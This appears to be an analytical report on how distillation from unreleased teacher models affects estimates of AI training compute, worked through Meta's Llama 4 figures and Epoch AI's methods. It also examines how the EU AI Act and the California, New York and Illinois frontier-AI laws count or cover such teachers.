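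Busbridge and colleagues use the same three terms, but whether a developer has to count the two teacher terms depends on its situation. A company that already has the teacher can ignore the compute used to train it but has to count the compute used to run it for the new student. A company that trains a teacher and reuses its stored predictions for many students has to count the teacher's training compute but can ignore the compute used to run it.

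Whether distillation beats ordinary training can depend on whether the total includes the compute used to train the teacher. "Distillation Scaling Laws" found that if the teacher already exists or will have many students, distillation performs better up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, putting all the compute into training the student on plain text works better.

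The formula for teacher passes assumes the teacher supplies soft targets. If the teacher generates training text instead, the analyst should count every token it generates, including those the developer discards. Behemoth would need about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. If Meta kept only a quarter of the text, producing a trillion usable tokens would take 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as Maverick's entire pretraining.

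An estimate then takes five steps:

1. List the student and every known or suspected teacher, with the evidence for each.
2. Estimate the student's own run.
3. Add the teacher's forward passes, leaving out any predictions that the developer reused from the teacher's pretraining.
4. Add each teacher's own training once.
5. Give a range, and say which total it is.

### The Llama 4 figures

Based on Meta's published figures, Behemoth's pretraining took about 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion, or 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The main uncertainty is the number of tokens, because the 30 trillion figure describes Meta's overall data mixture. The estimate would be 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with Maverick's 22 trillion tokens and 6.9 × 10^25 with Scout's 40 trillion.

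Meta's hardware figures provide a rough check. At 390 trillion operations per second each, 32,000 GPUs would need about 48 days to do that much computation. Meta hasn't published the length of the run, so this can't confirm the token count, but 48 days is normal for a large run. A result of four days or two years would have meant that one of the inputs was wrong.

The students' token counts and GPU-hours are in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, which reproduces Meta's model card.

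| | Behemoth | Maverick | Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 288 billion | 17 billion | 17 billion |
| Training tokens | About 30 trillion | About 22 trillion | About 40 trillion |
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| GPU-hours | About 37 million (calculated) | 2.38 million | 5.0 million |
| Operations per second per GPU | 390 trillion | 262 trillion (calculated) | 227 trillion (calculated) |

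Behemoth's training run used about 23 times as much compute as Maverick's own. Running Behemoth separately over all of Maverick's training text would have added 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Because Meta reused Behemoth's predictions for most of that text, the extra passes took at most half as much, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Total for Maverick (FLOP) | With codistillation | With separate passes for all the data |
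|---|---|---|
| Student-only compute | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Student plus teacher passes | 2.2 × 10^24 to 8.6 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Lineage compute | 5.4 × 10^25 to 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^25 |

Codistillation greatly reduced the compute needed to add Maverick to a project that already included Behemoth, but it reduced the lineage compute by only 10% to 19%, because most of that total is Behemoth's own training. All these figures exclude post-training. Meta ran large-scale reinforcement learning on Behemoth but didn't say how much compute it took.

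### Counting a shared teacher once

Excluding any extra teacher passes, Maverick's lineage compute is 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and Scout's is 5.6 × 10^25. Their sum is 1.1 × 10^26, but Meta's three pretraining runs together took 5.8 × 10^25. The sum is nearly twice as large because it includes Behemoth twice.

To estimate how much training compute a company used, an analyst should count each of its training runs once. Lineage totals are for describing individual models. Dividing a teacher's compute among its students is only an accounting convention. For example, dividing it by the number of tokens each student trained on would assign about a third of Behemoth's compute to Maverick and two-thirds to Scout, but Meta needed all of Behemoth to teach Maverick.

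When several specialist teachers start from one base model, an estimate should also count the base model's compute only once. If ten specialists each add 2% to that compute, the whole group took 1.2 times as much as the base model, not 10.2 times. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one large model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

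Lineage compute is less useful when a teacher contributed very little. OpenAI named GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, but we don't know how much of the data each generated. Adding all of their training compute to Astra's could make a minor source look as important as Behemoth was to Maverick. A better estimate gives the total both with and without such teachers.

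### Three ways to estimate one run

Epoch AI, which maintains the main public database of training compute, prefers to estimate the number of operations from a model's size and the amount of training data, as in the Behemoth calculation. This works well when the developer publishes both numbers.

The next best method uses hardware:

compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves, typically 30% to 50% for large runs. For example, OpenAI trained its image model iGPT-L for about 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA V100s, which each have a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

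Meta trained Behemoth in an 8-bit format at 390 trillion operations per second per chip, about 20% of an H100's peak speed in that format. Someone who knew the number of chips and the length of the run, and assumed the usual 30% to 50% of that peak, would have overestimated Behemoth's training compute by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5.

Codistillation creates another problem for this method, because the teacher and student train at the same time. An outsider who knew only how long the company's chips had run might attribute all the computation to the released model.

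When a developer publishes neither kind of information, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores:

1. For each benchmark, it collects the scores of models whose training compute it knows.
2. It fits an S-shaped curve to show how the scores rise with compute.
3. It reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score.
4. It takes the median of the answers from all the benchmarks.

To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% range of errors ran from 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25. The method did worst on DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model, overestimating its compute 4.6-fold.

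Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. A twofold or threefold difference between two speculative entries therefore means very little.

### How distillation biases the benchmark method

A good student scores higher than its own training run would lead us to expect, so the benchmark method will usually overestimate its student-only compute. Maverick shows how large the error could be:

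| Test before post-training | Llama 3.1 405B | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge and reasoning) | 61.6 | 62.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 74.4 | 77.6 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 34.3 | 31.7 |

An analyst who assumed that equal scores meant equal compute would estimate Maverick's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Llama 3.1 405B's. That is about 17 times the compute used to train Maverick itself, excluding its teacher.

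Distillation probably explains only part of that error, because Meta changed much else between the two models and the benchmark method seems to handle mixture-of-experts designs badly. Scout's results support this explanation. Meta says Scout was also distilled from Behemoth, and Scout's training run took almost twice as much compute as Maverick's, but its MMLU score is only 79.6. That score matches Llama 3.1 70B, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the same comparison overestimates Scout's compute by only about 50%. The biggest difference between Scout and Maverick is that Maverick has more total parameters.

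The benchmark method doesn't measure the teacher's compute, so the inflated estimate is not a measure of lineage compute, even though Maverick's 3.8 × 10^25 is much closer to its lineage compute than to its student-only compute. If Meta had used twice as much compute to train a Behemoth that was no better, the lineage compute would have nearly doubled while Maverick's scores stayed about the same.

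The method can also underestimate the training compute of a large model with disappointing scores. Epoch AI's benchmark estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, that would come to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or about two to nine times the benchmark estimate. The hardware estimate is better evidence in this case, since Epoch AI says it knows more about the cluster and the length of the run than about the FLOP count.

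If a teacher underperforms and its student does well, the benchmark method will make their training compute look more similar than it is. Behemoth scored only 3.9 points higher than Maverick on GPQA Diamond, although its training run was 23 times as large. An analyst with only these scores would have had little reason to suspect so large a gap in compute.

### Does Epoch AI count teachers?

Epoch AI's documentation says that a model's training compute total includes "pretrained base models used as components", but it doesn't mention distillation teachers. On a plain reading, the total for Ministral 3 should include the compute for the larger Mistral model that supplied its starting parameters, while Maverick's should leave out the compute for Behemoth, which supplied only training targets. Two students that depend equally on their teachers could therefore have very different totals.

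This is a reasonable rule for a database, because the student's own run is usually easier to estimate and developers often don't name the teacher. But people who use the database to judge how much compute a company needed to build a product should add the teacher's compute themselves. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether a small model's total should include a larger model that generated its synthetic data, but leaves it open.

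The database also covers only publicly known models. In its work on compute thresholds, Epoch AI assumed that the largest models at any given time would probably be publicly known. That was sensible in May 2025, just after Meta had announced Behemoth without releasing it, but it is less safe now that developers describe so few of their internal models.

Behemoth is the only Llama 4 model on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, and it is there only because Meta chose to announce it.

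### How hidden teachers flatten a trend

Without that announcement, Meta's largest training run of the year would also have appeared to shrink ninefold, from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 4.1 × 10^24 for Scout in 2025. It had actually grown by about a third.

Suppose a developer's largest run grows fivefold each year, from 1 unit of compute to 5, 25 and 125. It releases the models from the first two years. After that, it keeps the largest model as a teacher and sells a student trained with a twentieth of the teacher's compute. The released models' runs are then 1, 5, 1.25 and 6.25 units, so compute seems to grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of fivefold.

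The distortion is temporary if students keep the same size relative to their teachers. In the example, public compute falls once, when the developer starts to hide its teachers, and then grows fivefold a year again. Hidden teachers would keep flattening the trend only if students kept shrinking relative to their teachers or more developers started hiding their teachers.

Epoch AI has observed something like this flattening. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, while the compute of the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Epoch AI attributes this to the models with the most compute not always being the best. Either hidden teachers or better training methods would produce the same pattern, and GPT-5 is the clearest case for comparing the two explanations.

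### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI believes GPT-5's final training run instead used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In late 2024, they learned to train reasoning models, and extra post-training suddenly became very worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and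 $2 million of the older post-training.

That explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 to get an even better model. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked time. Reinforcement learning on a very large model needs slow, expensive experiments and many good training tasks, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

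A hidden teacher could also have made GPT-5 better than expected from its own compute. OpenAI has said it used models such as o3 to create training material for GPT-5. If it also used GPT-4.5, GPT-5's lineage compute would be greater than GPT-4.5's total, however small GPT-5's own run was. But there is no good evidence that OpenAI did this, and GPT-4.5 would not have been a hidden teacher, because customers had been able to use it.

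Epoch AI's explanation is the better one for GPT-5. It relies on methods OpenAI was known to be using, doesn't assume a giant model that nobody has seen, and accounts for GPT-5's particular strength in coding and other tasks that benefit from reasoning.

GPT-5's smaller training run didn't mean that OpenAI was using less compute overall. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, counting experiments.

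Epoch AI expected the dip to be short, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon rival pretraining. It forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the training compute figure needed to check the forecast.

### Working down from a company's total

A developer's chips and spending may be public even when it hides a training run. Epoch AI used press reports to break down OpenAI's 2024 computing costs into about $1.8 billion for serving models and $5 billion for research and training. It then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025.

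Those final runs cost about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. That spending could also include large models that OpenAI never released.

Small final runs are not peculiar to OpenAI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, studied two Chinese developers that had published their accounts before going public:

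| Company | Research and training compute | Share for final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The other 77% to 90% is not evidence of hidden teachers. Developers need many experiments to find out what works, and much of the spending buys less computation than it seems to. Denain and Wu point out that failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs leave chips idle more often during experiments.

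But the remainder is so large that the cost of training a teacher could easily go unnoticed in it. At $2 per GPU-hour, Behemoth's pretraining would have cost about $74 million, less than 2% of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024 on research and training outside its final runs.

Companies have far more chips now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips each of five developers was using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same peak speed). The last column shows how much computation a quarter of those chips could do in 90 days using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation.

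| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | A quarter of the chips for 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 0.9 × 10^27 |

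All five could have trained a model with roughly 10^27 FLOP in a few months, about 20 times the compute used to pretrain Behemoth. We therefore can't tell from chip counts which of them, if any, has a large hidden teacher.

### A ceiling on a hidden run

Chip counts are more useful for ruling out extreme claims. The following calculation gives the largest run that OpenAI could have completed in 2025 if it had stopped all its other research:

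1. OpenAI's capacity rose from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the start of the year to 1.74 million at the end. If it grew at a steady rate, the average was about 900,000.
2. About half of that went to research and training, or 450,000.
3. Over a year, this comes to 3.9 billion chip-hours.
4. An H100's peak 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, each chip-hour provides about 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP.
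5. The ceiling is therefore about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP.

An estimate based on spending is almost the same. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 spending on research and training compute at about $8 billion, which would buy 4 billion chip-hours at $2 each.

Most developers would not want a run to last a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are inefficient, because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods. Limiting the run to the last nine months of 2025 lowers the ceiling only slightly, to about 10^28, because OpenAI had most of its chips late in the year.

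The ceiling excludes, for example, a teacher trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which would be 100 times the largest publicly known run. It can't exclude anything much smaller. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken 9% of OpenAI's research compute for the year, and one the size of Behemoth's would have taken 0.5%.

The ceiling could also be somewhat too low. OpenAI could have borrowed chips from its products, achieved better utilisation, or used a 4-bit format on its newest chips. The size of its largest data centre doesn't set a tighter limit, because a developer can spread one run over several sites. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than any one cluster had.

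The limit for 2026 will be much higher. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, roughly three times as much as in 2025. According to Epoch AI (2026), the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could repeat Behemoth's pretraining in about 12 hours.

### The largest known runs

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly ten times Behemoth's. Estimates for newer models from other companies are mostly guesses based on how many chips those companies had.

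| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Reports about chips and training time |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 | Published size and data |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25, or 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 | Benchmarks, or estimated chips and time |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculation from earlier Claude models |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | xAI's statements, chips and training time |
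| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's summary figure |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 | Guess of 10 to 25 times GPT-4 |
| Claude Mythos | 1 × 10^27 to 1.3 × 10^27 | Guesses from Anthropic's chip supply |

The guess for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 comes from *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, which suggests that developers designed both models for the chips available in 2024.

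*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic used around 10^27 FLOP to train Mythos, based on its overall supply of compute. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a fuller calculation, which assumes that Anthropic devoted 300 megawatts of chips to the run, or about 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. These would perform about 4 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second at full speed, so three months at 40% utilisation gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The same calculation would apply to Spud, a model that OpenAI was developing at the time.

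These two estimates agree mainly because both start from the number of chips Anthropic had. They show that Anthropic had enough chips for a run of this size, but they don't show that the run took place. If Anthropic used a tenth of its end-of-2025 chips for three months, the figure would be 7 × 10^26. If it used a quarter, the figure would be 1.8 × 10^27. A central guess of 10^27 is sensible, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

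The guess would also affect estimates for smaller Claude models. If Mythos Preview generated some of the training data for Opus 4.7, which is plausible but unproven, the lineage compute of Opus 4.7 is probably at least 10^27 FLOP, regardless of the size of its own training run. That total would greatly exaggerate the teacher's importance if Mythos Preview generated only a little of the data.

Someone has probably trained a larger model since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest run today would be around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Grok 4's. Larger runs are probably missing from public estimates because developers have stopped publishing the details. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges having limited data on closed frontier models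 after early 2025.

Growth may also have slowed a little. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* projects that the largest runs will grow from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, its rough estimate for Mythos 5, to 2 × 10^28 in 2028, or nearly fourfold a year. With so few published figures, outsiders can't yet tell whether growth has slowed by that much or a few large runs have gone unannounced.

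## How laws count and cover unreleased teachers

The EU's AI Act and recent laws in California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to determine which AI models need the most oversight. An unreleased teacher raises two problems for each of them. Its compute may not count towards its student's total, and a law about products may not apply to a model that nobody can buy.

### A test case

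Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains a teacher with 1 trillion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens and keeps it internal. The developer then trains a student with 25 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens and sells it everywhere.

| What counts towards the student's total | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Only the student's own training | 5 × 10^24 |
| Also separate teacher passes over all the student's text | 7.1 × 10^25 |
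| Also the teacher's own training (2 × 10^26) | 2.7 × 10^26 |

The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the three states' is 10^26. The student's own training compute is below both. Adding the compute for the teacher's passes brings the total above the EU's threshold, and adding the teacher's training compute brings it above the states' threshold too.

### What counts in the EU

Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers.

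The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count a model's compute. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers should generally count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". But the Commission exempts "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", so the 2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the test teacher doesn't count.

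The compute used to generate the teacher's text counts toward the student's total, unless the text is publicly accessible. The developer has to include every sample, even those it discards. The test teacher uses 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so the student would reach the threshold once the teacher had generated 2.5 trillion tokens for it. A fine-tuning set of 600 million tokens, roughly what DeepSeek made with R1, would add almost nothing.

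The rule for soft targets is unclear, because the guidelines don't mention teacher passes that supply only probabilities. These passes probably count, since they contribute to the student's abilities and the exemption covers only the teacher's training. But with codistillation, most of the predictions come from the teacher's own pretraining, which is exempt. A developer could therefore keep a student below the threshold just by changing when it runs the teacher. For example, Maverick's pretraining total stayed under the EU threshold with codistillation, but running Behemoth separately over all of Maverick's training text would have pushed the total above the threshold.

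The result is different again if the student starts as a cut-down copy of the teacher, as Mistral's Ministral 3 models did. The guidelines tell developers to include the compute used to produce any existing parameters they build on, so this student's total would include the teacher's full 2 × 10^26 FLOP. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, counts the original model's compute for distilled models too. That is right for a cut-down copy, but it conflicts with the exemption if the student was trained from scratch.

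### Is an internal teacher on the EU market?

The Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, which normally means supplying it to someone else. But the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market also include using it for "internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service".

On a broad reading, this covers the test teacher, because the developer needed it to make the student. On a narrow reading, it covers only models that help run a service, such as one that screens customers' requests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model favours the narrow reading, since it excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and training a student is development work. The narrow reading is probably right for a model used only to train students, but only the EU's Court of Justice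 can settle the question.

The developer's plans may also matter. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. A developer can know this before training ends because it plans its compute in advance. For models already in training when the rules took effect in August 2025, the Commission expected notice from companies that intended to put them on the market. The Commission would therefore probably hear about a planned flagship that later failed, as Behemoth did, but perhaps not about a model that the developer always meant to use only as a teacher.

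The guidelines also leave open the possibility that a student counts as a later version of its teacher, in which case selling the student would bring the teacher under the law. They treat everything a company does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model's life, and they acknowledge that distillation makes the boundaries hard to draw. This reading is plausible for a cut-down copy of the teacher, but a stretch for a student with its own 33-trillion-token pretraining run.

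Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover. The responsible unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Its best evidence of a hidden teacher may be the training-data summary that the developer has to publish for the student. The test student needs one because it is well above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough guide to what makes a model general-purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged unreleased models in their summaries.

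### California's rules on internal use

California's SB 53 applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" (text reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

A student trained from scratch isn't a modification of its teacher, so the teacher's training probably doesn't count. A lawyer could argue that "include" leaves room for other kinds of compute, but even counting all the teacher passes, the test student's total would be only 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A cut-down copy of the teacher is more likely to qualify as a modification, in which case the teacher's training would count.

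The law covers the teacher because it applies to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". But a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model, which means making it available to a third party. In the test case, the developer never deploys the teacher, and the student isn't a frontier model, so the developer doesn't have to publish a report on either.

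Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have duties that apply to internal models:

- They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, how they decide whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and how they secure unreleased parameters.
- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

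All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including incidents involving internal models. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The summaries are confidential. Lawmakers removed a requirement to disclose these risk assessments publicly, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The law also doesn't require a developer to list the models a teacher has trained. If the test teacher passed a dangerous flaw to its student, officials might have a summary of the teacher's risks without knowing that it had trained the student.

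### New York's deleted distillation clause

The original version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, as well as models distilled from them, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) adds that the distillation had to cost more than $5 million in compute. The law defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

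This clause would probably have covered the test student. Training the teacher would cost about $285 million and training the student about $11 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and the speeds Meta achieved with Llama 4.

The clause had weaknesses, though. Its limit was in dollars, so which models it covered depended partly on the price of chips. At the same rate, Maverick's training would have cost $4.8 million, just under the limit, and Scout's $10 million. Neither would have been covered anyway, because Behemoth's pretraining took less than 10^26 FLOP. The phrase "supervised learning" might also have excluded on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student writes.

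In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that, according to Cooley, removed the distillation clause and the $100 million condition. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version uses California's definition of a covered model and much of its other text. The New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, therefore does not cover the test student.

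It is less clear whether the law covers the teacher. The law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate text defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party", so an internal teacher isn't deployed anywhere. If the developer trains and runs it entirely in other states, New York's law may not apply to it. It is unclear whether the teacher is "operating" in New York if an employee there uses it remotely.

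### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It has the same 10^26 threshold, so it covers the test teacher but not the student. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

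Under an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models, so it wouldn't reveal the teacher.

The annual audit is more promising. The same text requires large developers to hire an independent auditor from 2028 and provide all the materials reasonably necessary to check their compliance, including with the rules on internal use. The auditor could therefore learn about a teacher unknown to customers. The public would get only a summary and a redacted report.

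### The results side by side

| Law | Is the test student above the threshold? | Does the law cover the internal teacher? | Who might learn about the teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if enough of the teacher's passes or text counts | Unclear, probably not | The public, through the student's training-data summary |
| California SB 53 | No | Yes | State officials, in confidence |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes, if the developer trains or runs it in New York | Probably state officials |
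| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes | State officials, and an auditor from 2028 |

A somewhat smaller teacher could fall outside all four laws. Behemoth's pretraining took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the state laws' thresholds. That is well above the EU's threshold, but the EU's duties might not apply to a similar model that stayed internal.

### Should the teacher's compute count?

Regulators use training compute as a rough measure of ability, but a good teacher makes its student more capable than the student's own compute suggests, as Behemoth probably did for Maverick. The EU's exemption for teachers is also hard to reconcile with its rule for cut-down copies, because a student trained from scratch on a teacher's predictions can gain as much ability from the teacher as a student that starts with some of the teacher's parameters.

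Ignoring the teacher's compute also makes the rules easier to avoid. A developer could put most of its compute into an internal model and sell a student just below the threshold. Under the state laws, the duties on internal use would still apply to a large enough teacher, but customers would get no transparency report on the model they use.

However, counting the teacher in full would put heavy duties on some very weak models. A student with 1 billion parameters could run on a phone, yet its total would exceed 2 × 10^26 FLOP if it learned from the test teacher. Any model distilled from that student would inherit the same total. France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU threshold, which would cover fewer models, to reduce the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*.

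The total would also be hard to verify. A start-up that trains on Claude's answers doesn't know how much compute Anthropic used to train Claude. A developer that uses its own teacher knows this figure, but a regulator can't check it without first learning that the teacher exists. Developers that disclosed their teachers would therefore take on duties that developers hiding theirs avoided.

The objections are convincing for small students but much less so for large ones. A better rule might cover a student only if its teacher's training used more than 10^26 FLOP and its own used more than, say, 10^24. This would resemble New York's deleted clause, but with a limit that doesn't change with chip prices. It would cover the test student but not the phone-sized one. It would still depend on developers disclosing their teachers.

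### Other places to draw the line

A law could apply to every general-purpose model from a large developer, without anyone having to work out which model taught which. The three states already have a revenue test, but it only decides which frontier developers have the heavier duties, and doesn't extend coverage to models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Revenue also understates the size of a well-funded company that sells little because it keeps its best models internal.

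Spending on compute would be a better test for such a company, because an unreleased teacher adds to its computing bill even if the company never announces the model. New York's original law used this kind of test, covering developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and $100 million in total. However, regulators would need access to the company's accounts, and a rule that covered all of a large company's models would include many harmless ones.

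Another option is to measure ability directly. The Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This could cover a strong student however it was trained. But a developer can't be sure before training whether its model will qualify. The result may also depend on which tests are used, because a student can nearly match its teacher in mathematics but be far behind in science. Regulators also can't test a teacher they don't know about. In February 2026, the Commission gave work on its systemic-risk criteria a lower priority than a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

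That review could make the treatment of teachers more important. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that two months later the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, even though tens of models were likely to pass it within months. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the test student would be below it even with every teacher pass included, and would exceed it only if the teacher's own training were counted.

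By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider whether people outside a company can verify which models and developers the law covers. This requirement will make it hard to recommend counting a teacher's compute unless developers also have to disclose their teachers.
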